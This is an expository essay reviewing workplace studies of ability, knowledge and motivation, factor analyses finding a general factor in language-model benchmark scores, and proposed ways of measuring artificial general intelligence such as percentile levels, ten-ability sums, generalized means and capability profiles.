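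Schmidt and colleagues found that job knowledge was the strongest determinant of performance on the work samples. Ability had a substantial effect on knowledge and a smaller direct effect on performance. Among people with equal experience, ability had a considerably stronger effect on knowledge and a considerably stronger indirect effect on performance. They limit these conclusions to jobs of intermediate complexity, where people average two or three years' experience but differ widely in how much they have. The data also can't confirm the causal order that path analysis assumes.

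Other studies broadly agree. *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* (2005) tested 200 undergraduates on a simulated truck-dispatching job. Job knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did, and ability affected performance through that knowledge. In *Models of Supervisory Job Performance Ratings*, Borman, White and colleagues (1991) partly confirmed Hunter's earlier model of this kind among 4,362 US Army personnel in nine jobs. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* reports a 2022 reanalysis in which Paul Sackett and others estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.31 for cognitive ability. This modest difference doesn't make ability a less important cause, since ability helps people acquire some of that knowledge.

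The workplace studies support Luuk's view that intelligence can raise knowledge over time, but they don't test the IKC term. In his axioms, knowledge limits what intelligence can achieve, whereas in the studies ability improves performance by producing knowledge. That could happen without any multiplication, if ability added to knowledge and knowledge added to performance.

Practice also seems to change how much ability matters. *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* (1989) proposes that ability is critical while workers learn new tasks, and less so once the tasks are familiar. In an analysis for the US Air Force, Hulin, Henry and Noon found that common ability tests predict performance less well as time and practice accumulate. Some of this decline may occur because people change after taking the test. The decline still fits the idea that intelligence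 adds less once someone knows the job, whereas the formula implies that it adds more.

### Opportunity to perform

Control is harder to find in this research. In *The Missing Opportunity in Organizational Research*, Blumberg and Pringle (1982) argued that theories of work predicted individual performance poorly because they ignored the opportunity to perform. A skilled surgeon can't operate without an operating theater, however motivated she is. They proposed a model in which opportunity interacts with capacity and willingness, which PeopleShift's *Blumberg Model of Performance* describes as roughly ability and motivation.

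Opportunity is broader than control in Luuk's sense. In a later article, *What Really Determines Job Performance?*, Pringle and Blumberg (1986) blame the disappointing performance of promising employees on workplace flaws such as a lack of good role models or challenging work. A role model supplies knowledge, or perhaps motivation, more than permission to act. The 1982 article supports Luuk's general point that ability needs opportunity, but it proposes a model for study and does not measure the size of the interaction.

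### Whether ability and motivation multiply

The best data on whether the factors multiply concern ability and motivation. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2018) pooled 55 samples with 11,283 people from workplaces, training courses and laboratory tasks. After correcting for unreliable tests and for samples that covered only part of the range of scores, they found that performance correlated 0.44 with ability and 0.29 with motivation. Ability and motivation were almost unrelated to each other (0.07).

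In 40 of the samples, with 8,507 people, the researchers could also test whether ability and motivation multiply. Predictions based on a simple sum of the two correlated 0.56 with performance, and adding their product raised this only to 0.58. The product accounted for about 9% of the explained variance overall, 17% for performance in actual jobs and 2% in the laboratory. The researchers had expected the effect to be stronger in the laboratory.

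If ability and motivation multiply, ability should predict performance more strongly among highly motivated people. The slope linking ability to performance rose only slightly, from 0.22 for people one standard deviation below average in motivation to 0.25 for those one standard deviation above. In about a third of the 67 individual analyses, the slope rose by at least 0.10 between low and high motivation, and in a quarter it fell by at least that much.

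The data don't quite rule out a pure product, in which the slope for ability is proportional to motivation measured from a true zero. Slopes of 0.22 and 0.25 would then put the average person about sixteen standard deviations above zero motivation. With zero that far away, a product would look almost exactly like a sum over the range of motivation found in real workplaces.

Vancouver and colleagues criticized the analysis in 2021. They argued that its method credits the separate factors with variance they share with their product. They also imagined a strong man with no wish to lift a barbell and a willing man who is paralyzed. Neither lifts anything, as multiplication predicts, whereas a sum would predict some performance from each. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, replied that such people don't appear in real workplaces, because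 employers don't hire people who can't do the job at all, and people with no motivation tend to quit or get fired. They also applied their critics' preferred test to 69 data sets, and in 90% of the analyses the interaction wasn't statistically significant. But many of the samples were probably too small to detect a modest interaction, which weakens this evidence. They also didn't test the case where one factor is zero, which is the basis of Luuk's argument for multiplying.

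A tester can reduce a factor to zero far more easily for an AI agent than for an employee, by taking away all the agent's tools or all its documents. Luuk calls on researchers to use real AI agents to test his speed-up bound and the effect of delays, but he reports no such tests.

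## General intelligence in psychology and in AI benchmark scores

The ability tests in those workplace studies go back to a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Spearman attributed this to a single underlying quantity he called *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in the benchmark scores of language models, and some have proposed using it to define artificial general intelligence. But *g* is a much narrower idea than general competence, and it leaves out control.

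### From a table of correlations to g

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between a wide range of human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman's correlations were all positive, a pattern psychologists now call the *positive manifold*.

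To extract g, a researcher puts the correlations into a matrix, with one row and one column for each test. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is the *first principal component*, and its variance is the matrix's first *eigenvalue*. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the variance just by using larger weights.)

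Suppose five tests all correlate with one another at 0.875. Each test has a variance of 1 after standardizing, so the total variance is 5. The tests are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/√5. The variance of the weighted sum is then

(5 + 20 × 0.875) / 5 = 4.5

The 5 inside the brackets comes from the tests' own variances, and the 20 comes from the ten pairs of tests, each counted twice. The first component therefore accounts for 4.5/5 = 90% of the variance, and the other four components share the remaining 10%. You could predict all five of a person's scores quite well from their position on the first component alone.

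For *k* tests that all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*. At a typical human correlation of 0.475, this is 58% for five tests and 52% for twelve. Even five unrelated tests would give 20%, so using few tests inflates the first component's share. In people, g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

*Factor analysis* is a closely related method that separates the variation a test shares with the other tests from the variation specific to it, including measurement error. A common rule for deciding how many factors to keep is *parallel analysis*, which retains only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data with the same number of people and tests.

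### Fluid and crystallized ability

Some tests, such as those of vocabulary and reading, correlate more closely than g alone would explain. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model accounts for this by arranging abilities in three levels: g at the top, about 16 broad abilities in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that nearly all major IQ tests follow this model. Some researchers have also based scores for artificial general intelligence on it.

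Two of the broad abilities matter most here. *Fluid* ability is the capacity to reason about new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. The classic test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists the model's subdivisions of fluid ability as deductive, inductive and quantitative reasoning. *Crystallized* ability is the knowledge and skills a person has acquired through learning and experience. A vocabulary test is a typical measure.

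The psychologist Phillip Ackerman drew a similar distinction in 1996. As Luuk summarizes it, *intelligence as process* is how efficiently someone reasons, and *intelligence as knowledge* is the information someone has about particular domains. Ackerman counts both as intelligence. Luuk uses the word only for the first, because a person can be intelligent but uneducated, or educated but unintelligent.

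Fluid ability therefore roughly matches what Luuk calls intelligence, and crystallized ability roughly matches what he calls knowledge, though neither match is exact. Luuk compares two systems that have the same knowledge, whereas a fluid test is designed to make knowledge irrelevant. Knowledge still helps somewhat, since someone who has practised matrix puzzles has learned which rules to look for. Crystallized ability includes only what is in a person's head, while Luuk's knowledge also includes everything she may look up. Letting her bring a textbook to an exam would increase her knowledge in his sense but not her crystallized ability.

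The psychological model also has places for memory, speed and perception, which the competence circuit lacks.

### Rival explanations of g

The positive manifold is one of the best-established findings in psychology, but psychologists still disagree about why it exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. *Psychometric* g is the first component, a statistical summary that hardly anyone disputes. *Psychological* g is a hypothesized capacity inside each person that causes the scores to correlate.

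Spearman believed in a common cause, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, neural efficiency and a particular network of brain regions. If one of these is right, anything that strengthens the cause should improve performance on every test, especially those most closely related to g. Among people with equal g, none should tend to do better than the others across all the tests.

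Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern doesn't require a common cause. In his *sampling theory*, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Suppose every test uses a random half. Any two tests then share a quarter of all the elements, which is half of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at 0.5. Psychologists find about the same figure in people. The theory predicts that two tests will correlate more closely the more elements they share, and that damage to a few elements can impair some abilities and spare others.

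According to *mutualism*, abilities start out largely unrelated and help each other grow. A child with a good vocabulary follows her arithmetic lessons more easily, and arithmetic later helps her with science. On this view, correlations between abilities should become stronger as children develop, and training one ability should eventually improve others.

According to *process overlap theory*, most tests require specialized processes and a few general ones, such as keeping attention on the task. The general processes are a bottleneck, because someone who loses track of the problem fails however good her specialized skills are. Tests that depend heavily on the general processes should therefore correlate most strongly with each other, and correlations between tests should be higher among people whose general processes are weak. Spearman had already suggested that g is stronger in less able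 groups, but this is still controversial.

All four explanations can account for the same correlation matrix, so we can't tell from the matrix which is right. Experiments would help, for example by training one ability and checking which others improve. Such experiments are much easier with language models than with children, since a developer can train two copies of a model on different material and compare them.

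### Why g is not general competence

If every person in a sample gained 20 points on every test, they would all be more competent. But the correlations between tests, the first component and each person's position on it would stay the same, because they depend only on how far each score is from the average. A hundred identical copies of a highly competent agent would have no g, since their scores wouldn't differ.

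Researchers have also found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. This means a dog that does well on one task for dogs tends to do well on others, but it doesn't show how many kinds of task dogs can manage.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) also say that g is a feature of the sample and not of any agent in it. They add that test designers remove questions that everyone passes or everyone fails, because such questions don't distinguish between people. So g leaves out abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognizing a face or following a simple conversation, although these account for much of people's general competence.

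Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose measuring generality for each agent separately. They imagine two agents with the same average score of 0.625. One reliably solves easy problems and fails more often as they get harder. The other does moderately well at every level of difficulty because it always fails in one subject. They count the first as more general because it covers all subjects up to some level of difficulty. On 25 letter-series problems, one person they tested was more general by this measure than a computer program, but less capable.

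These measures of general intelligence have no counterpart to control. An IQ test gives everyone the same booklet, pencil and time limit, so the permitted actions don't vary and can't correlate with anything. Most comparisons of language models also keep the permitted actions the same, and even benchmarks that require tools usually give every model the same ones.

If testers did let control vary, the first component would probably capture much of that variation. Suppose half the models in a study could use a calculator and a search engine. They would do better on many tests at once, which is the pattern that produces a general factor. Nobody could tell from the factor alone whether those models had more intelligence, knowledge or control.

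Krakauer objects to testing models without their tools, which he compares to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write anything down. Like Barack and Jaegle, he concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together. This conclusion again leaves open how much each contributes.

### The general factor in language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded benchmark results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 models. They analyzed scores on twelve tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

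Both figures are higher than the usual human ones, partly for mundane reasons. Many of the tests had hundreds of questions or more, which reduces the effect of luck on scores, and models don't get tired or distracted. On the six tests with the fewest questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good test battery for humans, and none of them measured spatial ability.

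Later studies also found that a single factor accounts for most of the variance in scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one that accounted for 75%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though parallel analysis allowed up to three factors. The most recent study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), uses data from a public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. Its first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance and is the only one that parallel analysis retains.

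However, the result depends on which tests the researchers include. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks, and a single factor explained only 47% of the variance. Three factors fitted best, and two of them were almost unrelated. One factor had tests of whether models refuse harmful requests at one end and a test of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones at the other. A model that refuses readily does well on the former and badly on the latter. Such benchmarks measure a model's inclinations at least as much as its abilities, which probably explains much of the difference.

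| Study | Models | Tests | First factor's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 (safety) | 47% |

(Zhu's 96 include some models more than once, with different settings for how much they reason.)

Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict a hidden score. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of tools in several steps. Zhu hid one of these four at a time and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks slightly better. But their advantage appeared only with linear prediction methods and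 reversed with methods based on decision trees. The four work benchmarks also didn't form a separate factor. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between current models, though there is some evidence of structure that it misses.

### Release dates, size and shared data

Later models tend to be better at everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. A trend like this can produce a general factor by itself. Suppose the average score on every test is 40 in one year, 60 in the next and 80 in the third. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and scores on different tests are uncorrelated. If a sample contains equal numbers of models from each year, any two tests will correlate at about 0.73, and the first principal component of five such tests will explain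 78% of the variance.

Psychologists would have the same problem if they tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together, which is why IQ tests compare people of the same age.

Zhu corrected for this by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. The correction lowered the general factor's share of the tests' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change is very wide, from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Krakauer made a similar correction to his set of five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Release dates therefore seem to explain part of the general factor but not most of it.

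It isn't obvious that one should remove the trend. Developers may have found improvements that help with every kind of task, and the correction subtracts those too. The correction is useful for comparing models released at about the same time, but it understates the field's gains in general ability.

Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found a dominant factor in scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks, and it appeared to largely reflect the number of parameters. Removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

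Kearns then built a model that includes size explicitly. Instead of one dominant factor, it has three factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes this change to the inclusion of size, but a version without size gave almost the same result, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Both versions use a transformation that stretches out differences between scores near 0% or 100%, which is probably the main reason the dominant factor disappeared. In Zhu's data, however, a similar transformation raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. Such percentages depend heavily on technical choices, so small differences between studies mean little.

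Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and noted that many were modified or merged versions of a few originals. Counting these near-copies separately makes the results look more precise than they are and gives the largest model families too much influence. But the copies don't seem to create the general factor, since its share rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one entry for each underlying model. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and found that the one with no link between benchmarks fitted worst. They chose a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

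Krakauer also suggests that scores may correlate because developers train their models on much of the same text. Shared text contributes to a general factor only if some models have absorbed more of it than others, or more of the parts that help with many benchmarks. If every model had learned the same things from it, the text couldn't explain why some score higher than others. Thomson's theory describes this situation well if facts and methods from the training data take the place of his mental elements. A model trained on the answers to several benchmarks would also do better on all of them, without any gain in general ability.

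### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the 90% figure comes from the 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks. To look for changes over time, he divided the models into four periods and used four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

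| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the rise to a time when all the laboratories took the same approach, using larger models and more data. He thinks the fall came as they began to specialize in reasoning, programming and tool use.

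The last figure is very weak evidence. With four models and four tests, random scores would typically give the first component more than half of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor in this period. He puts more weight on the previous step, which he also finds with five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77%. But each of those two periods had only seven models.

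Saturation could explain much of that fall. As models approach a perfect score on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink, and more of what remains comes from quirks of the particular test. If overall ability contributes 9 units of variance to each score and the test's own quirks contribute 1, any two tests correlate at 0.9. If the models then become more alike and overall ability contributes only 3 units, the correlation falls to 0.75. With four tests, the first component's share drops from about 93% to 81% without any model specializing. This drop is almost exactly the same as the one in Krakauer's table. Between the two periods, average performance on his five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, so some narrowing of this kind is likely.

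Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of hidden trade-offs, in which improving one ability weakens another. However, removing the first component produces negative correlations even when there are no trade-offs. If five tests are equally correlated, the first component is proportional to each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores then add up to zero, so a model above its average on one test must be below it on another. The remaining correlations are all −1/4, which is close to the average he found.

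Scores on the two hardest benchmarks, in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, were still correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and programming (0.53). This suggests there may be two narrower groups of abilities under the general one, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

One factor still dominates Zhu's sample, which is newer than Krakauer's and uses three times as many benchmarks as his table, so the general factor doesn't seem to be disappearing. This doesn't rule out some weakening, because Zhu's sample mixes models from different dates, which strengthens the factor. A fair test would compare models released within a few months of each other, on benchmarks hard enough to separate them, and repeat this over several years. Saturation makes that difficult because researchers have to keep replacing the tests. In *The Price of Intelligence*, between one and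 six benchmarks count as saturated, depending on how close to the ceiling the scores have to be.

### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid deciding whether it was intelligence. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had argued earlier that *achievement* was probably the better word for what language models show. The problems on an intelligence test have to be new to the person taking it, and a model trained on a large part of the internet may have seen very similar ones. Ilić and Gignac also cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman's response to Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Detterman thought the victory was weak evidence of intelligence, because IBM had built Watson to answer that kind of question. He proposed giving such systems new tests that their developers couldn't prepare for.

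The factor analysis gives this view some support. Besides the general factor, Ilić and Gignac found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and specialist knowledge, and no separate factor for fluid reasoning. Krakauer describes them as concluding that the models show achievement, but they leave the question open. They had good reason to, because two of their three tests of fluid reasoning were mathematics problems and none resembled Raven's matrices.

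Haznitrama and colleagues did use such matrices, with up to ten models. Scores on the picture version were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09), but among six models they correlated at 0.87 with scores on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. This looks like a separate fluid ability, but trouble reading the images could also explain it, since some models described shapes that weren't there. On a version written in letters and symbols, the best models did at least as well as people, who found that version much harder than the pictures.

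Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether models differ in reasoning or in knowledge, because better reasoning and broader training data would each raise many scores at once. Performance on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence. The games of ARC-AGI-3 come closer to Detterman's proposal than any of the benchmarks in these factor studies, although the scores don't show how much the models were trained on similar games.

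## Proposed measures of artificial general intelligence

A general factor summarizes how models differ from one another. It doesn't show how close any of them is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work that people can. To measure that, researchers have to choose a set of tasks, a standard of performance and a way to combine the results. Their proposals differ on all three, and most measure intelligence and knowledge together.

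### Levels of performance and breadth

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
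| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. A *general* system must meet a level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to reach that level. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1. These systems could write short essays competently but were still poor at mathematics and unreliable on facts.

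A system's rating can depend on what "most" means. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 30th percentile on the other 40. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if "most" means 90%. Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also don't specify the tasks.

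The comparison with skilled adults also makes level 2 harder to reach than it sounds. If the tasks include contract law, organic chemistry and Mandarin, hardly anyone reaches the median of skilled adults on most of them, so a Competent AGI could have broader abilities than nearly every person.

Morris and colleagues rate a system by what it can do, even if many users get less out of it. They judged the image generator DALL-E 2 to be Expert, for example, although they thought many people got only Competent results because good prompts were hard to write. They rate autonomy separately, on six levels from "no AI" to a fully autonomous agent, because a developer can give a very capable system little freedom to act. They leave open whether the people a system is compared with should have tools, but suggest that the useful comparison for a self-driving car is probably a driver who has modern safety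 technology.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, whereas "narrow" and "general" are only two categories. Their own scale has six steps:

- G.0: no ability in any domain
- G.1: one task
- G.2: a group of closely related tasks
- G.3: several different domains
- G.4: most domains of human thought
- G.5: all of them

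They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. The objection to the two-column table is fair, but it applies less to the definition behind the table, since Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which can be large or small. The new scale is still coarse, because it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer, at the same level as ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat.

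That difference appears instead in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call *efficacy*, which is close to Luuk's control. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5, ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3 and the Waymo car scores 4. Giving a model more tools can therefore raise its score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring an agent's influence by its empowerment, on a scale from 0 to 1 with boundaries at about a third and two thirds. But empowerment is measured in bits and has no general upper limit, so someone would first have to decide what counts as 1.

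### Adding up ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
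| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition comes with a list of tasks that anyone can try on a system by hand, rather than an automatic test. Some tasks are very easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two models, so current models have no official scores.

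Neither model earned anything for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's preferences and recalling a story later. The AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* describes this as a form of amnesia, since the model has to learn the context again in every conversation. Developers partly make up for it by letting models read very long texts at once. (The newsletter gives GPT-5 58% instead of 57%, as does Fourati, who uses the same abilities.)

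Intelligence and knowledge appear in separate rows, but the total combines them. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for the first three abilities, which depend heavily on acquired knowledge, and 28 of the 70 points for the rest. This difference is not visible in the total of 57%. Ability above the level of an educated adult also earns no points. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that row.

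Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. This mostly removes differences in control, although the speed tests include moving a mouse pointer, and the hearing and speech tests include how natural the system's voice sounds. They weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but this makes reaction time and similar kinds of speed count as much as reasoning.

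### Whether one weak ability should lower the score

Fourati objects that with an arithmetic mean, a system could look general while failing completely at something essential. His alternative uses the *generalized mean*. For *n* scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(*p*) = [(s₁^*p* + … + sₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

The number *p* determines how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

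Suppose a system scores 0.9 in nine abilities and 0.1 in the tenth:

- The arithmetic mean is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.82.
- The geometric mean is (0.9⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10), or about 0.72.
- The harmonic mean is 10/(9/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.50.

Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. The example system scores about 0.70 by this measure. Using the ability scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

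These low figures depend heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with one part in a million. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but one part in a thousand would have given about 31%, and one part in a hundred about 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to justify one of these values over another. Because the replacement value is so small, improving on a zero also has a large effect. Raising GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to 30% adds only 3 points to its arithmetic mean but raises its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

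Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales, and the puzzles don't test most of those abilities. GPT-6.2 has since solved nearly all such puzzles, but that doesn't show that its abilities are evenly balanced.

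How much a weak ability should count depends on how many abilities a typical task requires. Suppose a task succeeds only if every ability it needs works, and each ability works with a probability equal to its score. The table compares the uneven system above with one that scores 0.82 on all ten abilities, assuming each task needs a random selection of them.

| Abilities needed per task | Uneven system | Even system |
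|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

When each task needs one ability, the arithmetic mean is the average success rate. When each task needs all ten abilities, the success rate is the geometric mean raised to the tenth power, so the geometric mean ranks systems correctly. When tasks need several abilities but not all, a weak ability lowers the success rate somewhat more than the arithmetic mean implies, but much less than the harmonic mean does. Justifying a measure that penalizes imbalance therefore requires evidence of how many abilities real tasks need, which Fourati doesn't provide.

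The stricter measures can underrate people who have one severe weakness. A blind historian would score close to zero for vision. The arithmetic mean would lower her overall score by about a tenth, whereas the harmonic mean would reduce it to almost zero, though nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Much of her work doesn't need sight, and a screen reader replaces it in much of the rest. A bookkeeper who forgets every client overnight is more impaired, because nearly all of his work depends on memory and notes replace only part of it. It seems right that some weaknesses should pull down the whole score and others should not, but a formula that treats all ten abilities alike can't distinguish them.

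*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an even stricter rule. A system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and it reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family. Adding a test can lower a system's score but never raise it, so one badly designed test could keep an otherwise excellent system at a low level.

### Profiles instead of totals

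*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, is the most substantial new proposal of 2026, and it avoids this problem by giving no total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, producing outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, monitoring one's own thinking, and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the system secret tasks, checked by an independent party, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of these adults the system beats in each faculty.

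This is a much easier comparison than the one with skilled adults in "Levels of AGI". On questions about contract law, a system could beat 99% of the general sample and still be worse than most lawyers.

Few people score above the median in all ten faculties. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, roughly the figure for human ability tests, only one adult in eleven does. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone at almost anything on the list, which practically no individual can do.

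Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers increasingly don't reveal how the parts fit together and the model alone would behave differently from the product. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures, since questions about historical events no longer test a system's memory if it can search the internet. As a partial remedy, they would give the human participants the same tools. That makes comparisons with people fairer, but not comparisons between systems with different tools.

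The March 2026 proposal leaves processing speed out of its ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but it recommends measuring speed alongside each faculty. It is a plan and reports no scores for real systems. When it appeared, there were few good tests of attention, learning, social cognition or the monitoring of one's own thinking. The proposal also acknowledges that evidence is still needed that each faculty matters for real work.

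### Success at each level of difficulty

In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) draw the same distinction between capability and generality as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They plot an agent's success rate against difficulty. *Capability* is the area under the curve, and *generality* is how steeply the curve falls.

Suppose a test has eight levels of difficulty. One agent solves every task on levels 1 to 4 and none above that. Another solves half the tasks on all eight levels. The area under the curve of success rate against difficulty is 4 for both agents, so they are equally capable, but the first agent's curve falls more steeply, so it is more general. Adding eight harder levels that neither agent can solve lowers their average success rate from 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves the area at 4, so this measure of capability doesn't depend on how many impossible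 tasks the test contains.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo admit that a steep curve doesn't show whether an agent can handle very different kinds of task. If all the tasks were about chess, a chess program could get a perfect score for generality. The curve also depends on whose abilities the testers use to rate difficulty. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a computer, so an agent with unusual strengths will look less general on a scale based on human abilities than on one based on its own.

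They add a third quantity, *control*, meaning the agent's command of its own behavior. This differs from people's control over the agent and from Luuk's set of available actions. Their example is an agent that moves around a grid towards a goal and may fall into pits. Control is the maximum possible entropy (unpredictability) of the squares the agent visits minus the actual entropy, averaged over the grids where it nearly always succeeds. An agent that goes straight to the goal has high control, and one that wanders there at random has very little. Every agent has the same four moves, so control in Luuk's sense is the same for all of them.

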